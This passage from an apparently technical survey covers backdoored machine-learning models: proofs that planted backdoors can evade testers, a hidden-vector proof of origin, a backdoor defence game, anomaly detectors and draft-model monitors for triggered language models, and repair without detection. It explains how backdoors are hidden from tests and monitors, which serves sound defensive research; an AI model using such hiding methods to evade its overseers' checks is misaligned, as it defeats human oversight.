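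This is a good defence if the tester only wants to judge what the network does, but it is less convincing if the tester wants to know whether somebody tampered with it. Even harmless noise is evidence of tampering to the extent that it is more common in backdoored networks than in honest ones. That evidence would weaken if honest suppliers also added noise, for example to protect private training data, and the theorem would then describe the tester's real choice much better.

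Choudhary and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on backdoored models and noisy references. The mean advantage was 0.12, but they define advantage as an absolute difference, which is rarely zero in small samples. With ten models in each group, a detector that flagged models at random would average about 0.10 if it flagged a tenth of them and 0.18 if it flagged half. So a mean of 0.12 is compatible with no ability to detect the backdoor. All three detectors try to reconstruct triggers, so their failure is weak evidence about other kinds of test.

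A much simpler test does better on some of these models. The table shows the accuracy of one architecture, ResNet-18, on ordinary images, with standard deviations across ten random seeds.

| Dataset | Noisy reference | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 86.8% ± 0.6 | 78.3% ± 4.3 |
| SVHN house numbers | 94.3% ± 0.3 | 85.2% ± 5.2 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 94.4% ± 0.5 | 87.4% ± 3.3 |

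If the accuracies followed bell curves, flagging every house-number model with accuracy below 93.5% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the references, for an advantage of about 0.94. Measuring accuracy takes little time, and Choudhary and colleagues allow the defender access to the data distribution, so their theorem covers this test.

The result shows that the guarantee fails for these models, but it does not refute the theorem, which describes a limit as the layers grow. The models may be too small, or the experiments may depart from the theorem's conditions. For instance, Choudhary and colleagues report that θ did not grow faster than k, whereas the theorem requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / n). The vision transformers they tested lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, so accuracy would be a weaker test for those models. A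 buyer would also need to know the original model's accuracy to apply this test directly.

Eggen and colleagues keep ordinarily trained networks as the null hypothesis, which is the comparison a buyer cares about, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. Some of their backdoored ResNets also lost accuracy, with one falling from 93% to 84%. Their hidden direction comes from the classes the network has learned, so a tester can estimate it, and the planted clique argument no longer applies. The remaining obstacle to detection is the tester's uncertainty about how much clean networks vary along that direction.

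Eggen and colleagues cannot yet say how small the spike must be for their conjecture to hold. They expect a proof to need a mathematical description of the distribution of trained weights, which is still an open problem.

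## Planted structure that no test at all can reliably find

The white-box backdoors in the previous section are hidden only from fast tests. A tester with unlimited time could still find the sparse spike or the thin layers. In a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for one class of networks, those with and without a planted vector have almost the same distribution, so even a tester with all the weights and unlimited time can do little better than guess.

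The networks have the form M(x) = g(Ax) and meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, which training never changes. A has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m.
- The later layers, g, roughly preserve distances. They can't bring distant points close together or push close points far apart.
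- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The secret is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is very close to zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input changes every entry of the input but barely changes the output.

The third condition matters because every compressing matrix sends some vectors exactly to zero, and anyone can find them by solving linear equations. Those vectors nearly always contain fractions, so adding one to a whole-number input doesn't give another whole-number input. Finding a suitable whole-number vector is much harder. If A has only one row, a sign vector z splits n numbers into two groups, and Az is the difference between their sums. A hundred random numbers have about 6 × 10²⁹ splits, and the best one leaves a difference of around 10⁻²⁹. The best known polynomial-time method leaves a difference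 that shrinks far more slowly than the best split's as n grows. With m rows, the same split has to balance m lists at once.

### Counting the possible secrets

A sign vector z is near-cancelling for a matrix A if every entry of Az is within a small, fixed distance of zero, and N(A) is the number of such vectors. The theorem uses a distance large enough that clean matrices have near-cancelling vectors too. A planted matrix therefore contains nothing that a clean one lacks, and the difference is that somebody knows one of its near-cancelling vectors.

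As a testing problem, the null distribution is Gaussian noise. The alternative is the same noise conditional on one secret sign vector being near-cancelling, where the secret is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ sign vectors. A matrix with twice as many near-cancelling vectors is compatible with twice as many secrets, so its density under the alternative gains a factor of two:

planted density of A = null density of A × N(A) / E[N],

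where E[N] is the average of N over clean matrices. The likelihood ratio is therefore N(A)/E[N]. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test counts the near-cancelling vectors and flags the matrix if there are more than average. Even a tester with the complete list could not pick out the secret, because every vector on the list is equally likely to be the one.

Suppose half of all clean matrices have 90 near-cancelling vectors and the other half have 110. The average is 100, so planted matrices have 90 with probability 0.5 × 90/100 = 45% and 110 with probability 55%. Flagging every matrix with 110 catches 55% of the planted ones and 50% of the clean ones, for an advantage of 0.05, which is the most any test can achieve.

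If N were 0 for half of the clean matrices and 200 for the other half, its average would still be 100, but every planted matrix would have N = 200 and the advantage would be 0.5. The advantage depends on how much N varies relative to its average. In general, the total variation distance is half the average of |N/E[N] − 1|, which can't exceed the standard deviation of N divided by twice its mean. In the first example, this upper bound is 10/200, or 0.05.

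Bogdanov and colleagues note that in some cryptographic hash functions, algebraic symmetry gives every instance the same number of solutions. A planted instance then has exactly the same distribution as an honest one. A matrix of real numbers has no such symmetry, so most of their proof deals with the variation in the number of solutions.

### How far apart the distributions are

N varies because near-cancelling vectors are not independent. Let ρ measure the overlap of two sign vectors, from 0 when they agree in exactly half of their positions to 1 when they are identical. If one is near-cancelling, the chance that the other is too rises by a factor of up to (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). This factor is large for vectors that almost coincide, but such pairs are rare. Most pairs overlap by only about 1/√n, which raises the chance very slightly, but there are so many of these pairs that they cause most of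 the variation.

With m = 100 and n = 10,000, a rough calculation from these typical pairs puts the standard deviation of N at about 7% of its mean. No test could then have an advantage above about 0.035. The theorem itself gives a bound of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes as m grows. The distance therefore tends to zero if both m and n/m grow without limit.

A simple test, adding up the squares of all the weights, comes close to this limit. In a clean matrix, the sum has a mean of mn and a standard deviation of √(2mn). Planting removes nearly all the variation along one direction in each row, which lowers the mean by about m. In the example, the mean falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, but the standard deviation is about 1,414. A threshold halfway between the means gives an advantage of about 0.028, so the exhaustive count would add very little.

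As with the sparse spike, this small advantage adds up over many deliveries. Given about 2,200 such networks, each with a new first layer, a tester could use the average sum of squares to tell whether the supplier was planting vectors, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. The theorem protects a supplier who delivers one network or a few.

The distance does not vanish when m stays a fixed share of n. In this case, for matrices whose entries are +1 or −1, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* that N divided by its mean approaches a lognormal distribution, as long as near-cancelling vectors typically exist. Therefore, no test can have both error rates tend to zero. If m is a quarter of n and near-cancelling means within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, their formula implies a best advantage of about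 0.05 for large matrices.

If the entries were Gaussian and the proportions the same, a test using only the sum of squared entries would have an advantage of about 0.14. That test is useless on the matrices of Abbe and colleagues because every entry squares to 1. How hard a planted vector is to detect therefore depends on the distribution of the first layer's random entries as well as the layer's shape.

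### Why knowing the vector is valuable

The bound on the distance doesn't rely on any unproven assumption, but the claim that outsiders can't find a vector as good as the owner's relies on one. If someone discovered a fast way to find near-cancelling vectors, a planted network would still be just as hard to tell from a clean one, but anyone could find an equivalent vector, so the secret would give the owner no advantage.

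Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, give evidence that finding such vectors is hard. The best sign vectors bring the entries of Az within about 2^(−n/m) standard deviations of zero, but known fast algorithms reach only about √(m/n). For m = 100 and n = 1,000, these are roughly 0.001 and 0.3, ignoring constant factors. Part of the evidence is a proof that an algorithm that closed most of this gap would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

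Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output difference that an efficient searcher without the secret can produce between two distinct inputs. The denominator is the largest difference that adding z can produce. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something nobody else can. Their objection to the 2022 cosine construction amounts to saying that its strength is below 1. For their own networks, with depth d, they prove that the strength is at least of order

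aᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)),

where ε is any positive number, γ limits how unevenly the later weight matrices stretch different directions, and a is the slope that the activation function applies to negative numbers. The function is leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. With m = 100, n = 10,000, three layers, a = 0.01 and γ = 1, the expression is about 10²¹ if we ignore constants and ε.

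### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues compared the planted vector with the best vectors that three search algorithms found for matrices with 100 columns. The first algorithm picks the shortest column of the matrix, which means changing a single input number. The other two come from the 2025 paper, and the table gives the best of 100 runs for each. One processes the columns in random order, and the other, KernelRound, keeps only the signs of a vector with fractional entries. The table shows the length of Az, so smaller values are better.

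| Rows m | Planted vector | Shortest column | Random-order search | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector did between 200 million and about a billion times better than the searches, which allowed only the entries −1, 0 and 1. Judging by the 2025 results, allowing whole numbers up to 128 should help an outsider by a factor of at most 128, so the planted vector would still do more than a million times better.

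However, as the researchers say, these matrices lie outside the range of the statistical guarantee because the planted vector cancels too closely. In a clean matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns, the expected number of sign vectors that cancel as closely is below 10⁻⁷⁰. A tester who could check all 2¹⁰⁰ sign vectors would find one in the planted matrix and almost certainly none in a clean one, so the total variation distance is close to 1. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such matrices may still be computationally undetectable, but leave the question open. The table therefore illustrates how hard the planted vector is to find when finding it would prove that somebody had planted it.

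A fourth algorithm, LLL, is a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, and it is guaranteed to recover a planted vector that cancels closely enough. In runs with n up to 50 and n = (10/3)m, it failed whenever the planted entries were at least 10^(−m/3). For m = 15 and n = 50, that limit is 10⁻⁵. The same rule would give 10⁻¹⁰ for the largest matrix in the table, but LLL was not run at that size. The researchers expect rounding errors to make it fail beyond n = 50. This needs testing, because lattice software can calculate with more digits, and there are stronger reduction methods than LLL.

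They also applied the D'Agostino–Pearson normality test to the rows of a planted matrix. Every p-value was above 0.1, which they call strong evidence of normality. But the test was unlikely to find anything, because it measures only the skewness and kurtosis of each row and ignores the mean. The planted vector z in these experiments consisted entirely of ones, so every row summed to almost zero, and adding up a single row would have revealed this. Using all ones made no difference to the searches, which perform equally well whatever the signs in z. A real planter would use random signs, and then the row sums would look ordinary.

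### The demonstration on clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a complete network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers intended to place similar pictures close together. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network learned something useful even though its first layer was random and frozen. Adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot changed the embedding much less than switching to a picture of a different ankle boot.

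The first layer had m = 256 and n = 784, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. The bound gives little assurance at this size, although 0.57 isn't the distance itself because the theorem omits constants. If the planted vector cancels closely, the sum-of-squares test alone has an advantage of about 0.16. The researchers leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

The guarantee about strength is no more useful for this layer. 2^(n/m) is only about 8, while √(nm) is 448, so the lower bound on the strength is about 0.02 even before the activation functions reduce it. Making the vector cancel more closely would increase the strength but also make the planted matrices easier to distinguish from clean ones. The demonstration shows that the network can be trained and that the shift works. The theorem's two guarantees become useful together only when n is many times larger than m.

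### What the theorem does not cover

Developers usually train the first layer along with the rest. As in the previous section, this would not make planting easier to detect, but the theorem doesn't establish whether z would still cancel. A trained first layer is also no longer Gaussian noise, so the result doesn't apply to a network whose first layer someone altered after training.

The condition on later layers excludes many common designs. Ordinary ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, so it can make distant points coincide. A classifier that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores can do the same, which is why the demonstration produced embeddings instead. In such networks, a planted vector would still be hard to detect, and it would still work if small changes to the first layer's output had small effects later. But the proof that outsiders can't find equally good pairs of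 inputs would fail, because they might find pairs that the later layers bring together.

The secret also only lets its owner change an input while leaving the output almost the same. The owner can't use it to choose a new output. A language model that writes insecure code after a secret phrase has a different kind of backdoor, and this theorem doesn't imply that such behaviour can escape every test. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question.

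Another limit is numerical precision. In the theorem, the number of digits in each weight can grow with the network. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, cancellation to within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 30 decimal places, whereas 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits. By a rough estimate, rounding the weights of the 10-row matrix in the table to 32 bits would raise the planted value from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷, and rounding them to bfloat16 would raise it to about 0.005, only six times smaller than the best value found by search. Rounding removes most of what the owner gains from planting, though it doesn't make the planting easier to detect.

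### A hidden vector as proof of origin

The same mathematics can be put to benign use to prove who trained a model. The owner keeps the vector z secret and reveals it in a dispute. Anyone can then run the model on the inputs 0 and z and check that the outputs are closer than an efficient search could make them. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the check always accepts the owner's vector, and that an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a vector that passes, even with the full model.

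Clean networks also contain near-cancelling vectors, so the check depends on who can know one. Honest trainers who did not plant such a vector can't find one later, even in their own networks. The proof therefore shows only that its holder helped choose the first layer. If one company supplied that layer and another trained the rest, the first company could hold the proof.

An owner can reveal z as proof only once, because anyone who has seen it can repeat the demonstration. The researchers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let owners show that they know a suitable vector without disclosing it. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check only requires running the model twice.

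Their theorem covers the model as delivered and doesn't guarantee that the mark survives later changes. The 2017 watermark described earlier survived heavy pruning, but here random changes of about 1% to every first-layer weight would raise the planted value in the 10-row matrix to about 0.03, no better than the best search result. The mark is therefore more useful in disputes over exact copies than over modified ones. A cautious customer might also demand that the trainer take the first layer from publicly chosen random numbers, which would rule out both the backdoor and the proof of origin.

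## Judging single inputs, and repairing a model without finding the backdoor

A backdoor has to act on some input, even if no test can find it in the weights. An operator can therefore check whether a particular input activates a backdoor, instead of whether the model contains one. The operator can then block a suspicious request and keep answering the rest, which is milder than discarding the model, the only option for a buyer who distrusts all of it.

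### The defence game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this question into a four-move game between an attacker and a defender. All functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F, such as decision trees of limited size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
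2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of the inputs that D produces.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can draw more inputs from D, labelled by that function. The confidence is the probability that the defender wins against the best attacker. Guessing gives a confidence of 1/2, and a confidence of c corresponds to an advantage of 2c − 1. Since the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, the defender can only detect it from the function's behaviour on it.

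An example from the paper shows why the order of the first two moves matters. Suppose that each function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and that D makes all inputs equally likely. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the f that outputs 1 at x*, then an f* that outputs 1 at some other random input. The two functions differ on only two inputs, but the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender has a function that outputs 1 at one random input, plus a second random input unrelated to it, and can only guess which function it was given.

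This trick fails if x* is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f. The original function almost certainly outputs 0 at x*, so f* must output 1 there. Since f* almost never outputs 1 on a random input, the defender can flag any input where it does. Drawing the trigger this way favours the defender, because real attackers usually choose their own triggers.

### Defenders with unlimited time

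How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 in the example, because no function there answers 1 on two inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a large VC dimension, the best confidence is

1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε),

or 1/2 if that is higher. The symbol Θ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

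The defender reaches this confidence by learning from small samples.

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Predict the answer on the suspect input from this sample alone.
3. Repeat with fresh samples many times.
4. Flag the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

If the function has a backdoor, each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an altered answer. Most samples therefore contain only the original function's answers, and predictions from them tend to give the original answer at x*, which differs from the backdoored function's answer. A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include altered answers.

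Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the product of ε and the VC dimension is 0.001, so the best defender loses about one game in a thousand, up to a constant factor. With the constants from the proof, the loss rate is guaranteed to be at most about 1.5%. With ε = 10⁻³, the product is 1 and the defender can do no better than guess. The worst case is a uniform distribution over 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, with the original pattern chosen at random. Flipping one answer in a random pattern gives another random pattern, so the defender cannot tell whether an answer was flipped.

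For common neural networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights, so a guarantee for a network with a billion weights would require ε well below one in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a long secret phrase could easily meet that condition. But the defender would need samples of many billions of inputs, and the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

### Fast defenders

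Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence whenever ε is below one over some polynomial. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

A class of functions can be easy to defend but hard to learn, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared table of random answers. One example is a class of functions that read their answers from different parts of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f* and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which each function may treat one input as an exception, so the attacker always has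 a legal f*. The defender only has to read the function's description and check whether the suspect input is the exception. They have not found a natural class with this property.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient computation. The proof compares two cases. In the first, the defender receives a random input and an obfuscated function whose answers look random. In the second, the function's answer at that one input is flipped. Obfuscation hides whether the program treats the input specially, and because the answers look random, the defender can't work out the original answer. No polynomial-time method can therefore identify the correct case noticeably more than half the time.

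A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win this game, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial and ε is 2⁻ⁿ for inputs of n bits. Only computing time limits the defender, as with the white-box backdoors hidden by hardness assumptions.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on each, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reaches a given leaf at depth k. Suppose the original and backdoored trees disagree on an input x*, which reaches a leaf at depth k in the original and depth k* in the backdoored one. They then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs. So if the trees disagree on only a small fraction ε of inputs, at least one of the two leaves must be deep.

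With 1,000 leaves and ε = 10⁻¹², the two depths must add up to at least 40. A random input has a less than 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 or more in the original tree. The trigger is a random input relative to the original tree, so its leaf in the backdoored tree is almost always at depth 21 or more. Flagging every input that reaches depth 20 keeps the false-positive and miss rates below 0.1% each, and takes one evaluation of the tree.

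This defence examines how the function computes its answer, so Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence. They caution that simple versions can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula in which a single input is a backdoor, yet on random inputs every gate receives every pattern of values at least one time in eight. A monitor that looks for rare patterns at individual gates would therefore miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never becomes active.

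### Unusual processing in language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to neural networks. The defender records how a model processes inputs known to be harmless and flags any input the model processes differently. Unlike a probe trained on known triggers, the detector needs no examples of bad behaviour.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and sentiment. Each prompt contained a name, and the models learned to answer correctly for 16 names and to follow a faulty rule for another 16. The researchers fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising familiar names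 or questions.

| Detector | Uses unlabelled test inputs | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from the trusted average | No | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Isolation of activations from their nearest trusted neighbours | No | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Isolation, measured on each attention head's estimated effect on the answer | No | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | No | 0.64 | – |
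| Excess variation compared with trusted inputs | Yes | 0.94 | 0.79 |

If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal inputs would catch about 42% of anomalous ones at an AUROC of 0.85, and about 26% at 0.76. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 for city populations and 0.53 for sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule in both tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

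EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, had reported a higher average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test with only two names, Alice and Bob. Those detectors may have responded partly to the unfamiliar name, and adding names made detection harder on almost every task. Combining detectors may not help much, because most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more.

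Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random. They measure each copy's error on a set of trusted examples and on the suspect input, taking the original model's answer as the correct one. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for two inputs, the same weight changes should raise or lower the error on both. A suspect input therefore counts as an anomaly if its error doesn't rise and fall with the errors on trusted examples. The method doesn't compare activations, because an attacker can train those to look normal.

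They report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of language-model backdoor they tested, and the method still worked when attackers had disguised the activations. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 72% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be about 10,000 false alarms. Each check also runs the suspect input through all the altered copies, which could be too slow for every request.

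They explain the result by arguing that a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it must depend mostly on combinations of weights that those answers don't use. This may not always hold. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models whose makers planted harmless triggers during pre-training, and warns that such backdoors may use the same components as the model's normal processing. Detectors that look for unusual activations would then miss them. The method of Keenan and colleagues might miss them too, since the model would use the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs.

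A monitor that needs less compute compares two models' predictions. Many services speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. If the large model gives the next token probabilities p and the draft model gives q, the chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance between p and q. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of accepted tokens to detect triggers. When a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, a clean draft model still predicts the ordinary answer, so acceptance usually falls.

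They prove that the fall is at least

TV(clean, triggered) − 2 TV(clean, draft),

where TV is the total variation distance and "clean" and "triggered" refer to the large model's predictions. If the draft normally differs from the large model by 0.2, acceptance is 80%. A trigger that shifts the predictions by 0.9 must push acceptance down to 30% or less. But a trigger that shifts them by 0.4 or less, for instance by slightly changing the model's opinions, need not lower acceptance at all. Wen and colleagues tested the monitor with four kinds of backdoor on models with up to 32 billion parameters and report reliable detection. It depends on a clean draft model, which an operator could take from a trusted public source.

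Setting thresholds for such monitors also requires enough clean inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens rather than writing from left to right. Across four retrained models, its AUROC was at least 0.97 and its accuracy at least 88%. Its threshold was set on 50 clean prompts to target a 5% false-positive rate, and the check on clean models used 50 more for each setting. Even if none of those 50 raised an alarm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true false-positive rate would be almost 6%.

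### Repair without detection

A defender can also try to remove any backdoor without first finding out whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Two of them also helped prove the 2022 results on undetectable backdoors.

Their approach builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 81, and has the program compute 37 + 81, which is 18 modulo 100, and 45 − 81, which is 64. The user then has it compute 18 + 64, which is 82. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this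 with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program has a planted error at 37 + 45, because the user almost never runs it on that input.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor in a machine-learning model very broadly. A malicious supplier picks one of the many functions accurate enough to satisfy a customer, based on how it behaves on particular inputs. A secure repair must produce nearly the same distribution of results whichever accurate function the supplier delivered, so the supplier's choice, including any backdoor, has almost no effect on the result.

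An undetectable backdoor doesn't prevent the repair, because the repair treats clean and backdoored models the same way and its guarantee covers every sufficiently accurate function. The repair also needs only queries to the model, so it doesn't matter how well the supplier has hidden something in the weights.

The defender has to know that the model is accurate on average, which a modest number of labelled examples can confirm, and that the true relationship between inputs and answers belongs to a suitable family. The second condition is usually an assumption about the world, but it does not require trusting the supplier. The proofs cover three families, all for inputs drawn uniformly from their domain.

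| True answers are close to | Result of the repair | What the repair uses |
|---|---|---|
| A function of n bits with no small parity terms | A complete clean model | Queries and labelled examples |
| A linear function of n numbers | One clean answer at a time | Queries only, and their number doesn't depend on n |
| A polynomial of degree d | One clean answer at a time | Queries only, in proportion to d |

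A parity term is a product of some of the input bits, written as +1 or −1, and every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such terms. In the first family, every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. The defender queries the suspect model to find which terms matter, then estimates their weights from labelled examples that the supplier doesn't control. All sufficiently accurate models lead to the same list of terms, so the supplier can't influence the outcome.

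This family includes decision trees of depth at most log n. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples, so even an untrusted model saves the defender a lot of work. However, the proof requires an extremely accurate model. For 100-bit inputs, τ is 0.02, and the model can be wrong on at most about three inputs in a million.

For linear functions, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input x*. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the domain, so the model is probably right at both. The defender extrapolates linearly from the model's two answers to estimate the value at x*, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, instead queries points close to x*, where an attacker could have altered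 all the answers.

Extending the line magnifies the model's errors. If each input has 100 numbers, guaranteeing an answer accurate to within 1 unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d in n variables, the magnification grows roughly like (nd²)ᵈ, which quickly makes the method impractical.

The assumptions differ from those of the defence game in nearly every respect.

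| | Defence game | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and the true function | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input | Chance | The attacker |
| Access to the suspect function | Complete | Queries only |
| Goal | Recognise the trigger | Give an answer the supplier can't influence |

Repair thus protects against attackers who choose their own triggers, something the game does not allow. But the repaired answer at x* may still be wrong, because accuracy is guaranteed only on average. An honestly trained model can make the same kind of mistake.

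Repair can't work for every true relationship between inputs and correct answers. If the correct answers have no structure, a model's answers on other inputs give no information about the correct answer for x*, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the model is then no more useful than collecting a similar number of labelled examples. They don't know a general condition for when a relationship allows repair. Their proofs don't extend to recognising faces or writing text, where the true relationship has no known simple form.

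## Whether every improbable property has a checkable explanation

The decision-tree defence worked because a change that affects very few inputs has to produce a deep leaf in the tree. No theorem guarantees a comparable sign in neural networks, but some researchers conjecture that a similar rule holds for computation in general. They think that if a program has a property that a random program would almost never have, its structure contains a reason for that property, and someone could write the reason down in a form that a fast program can check.

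### Coincidences in mathematics

Mathematicians are confident that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If 3s made up 11% of the first million digits, mathematicians would look for a cause, because that excess would be 33 standard deviations in random digits. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, bases this attitude on the principle that whenever a surprising claim in mathematics holds, something explains why it does. He applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements.

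The explanation can be an informal argument rather than a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why, but their proof assumes strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, formulated a precise version in 2023. Eric Neyman and colleagues published it in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

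### The conjecture

The precise version is about reversible circuits, which pass a string of 3n bits through layers of gates. Each gate turns three bits into three bits, and different inputs always give different outputs, so the computation can run backwards. A random circuit has n² layers of n gates, wired at random, with each gate equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 possible gates.

A circuit C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and a string π, the advice, such that:

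- for every C with the property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

The advice is a certificate of structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because any input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. The advice for this circuit could identify the row of NOT gates.

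To see how unlikely P is, treat a random circuit as a random permutation of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. However, there are also a great many circuits.

| n | Chance that a random permutation has P | Number of circuits | Circuits expected to have P by chance |
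|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−445 | 10^6,414 | 10^5,969 |
| 16 | 10^−28,462 | 10^27,907 | 10^−555 |
| 20 | 10^−455,000 | 10^56,000 | 10^−399,000 |

Jacob Hilton explains that a coincidence needs a reason only if it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect it in any of the available cases. At n = 10, chance alone could produce an enormous number of circuits with property P, so they would not all need a reason. By this standard, P becomes unlikely enough to need one at n = 16.

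Circuits with the property still exist at larger sizes. The bit-flipping circuit alone makes up a larger share of all circuits than the estimated share for every circuit with the property combined. Neyman and colleagues infer that any circuit with the property has some special structure that the estimate does not account for.

ARC chose reversible circuits after two earlier attempts failed. The first attempt was to explain why an ordinary circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But many random single-output circuits give the same output for every input, so there is nothing surprising to explain. A verifier could also succeed without advice by trying a few inputs. The second attempt was about circuits that never output all zeros. This made sampling useless, but it still relied on ordinary random circuits.

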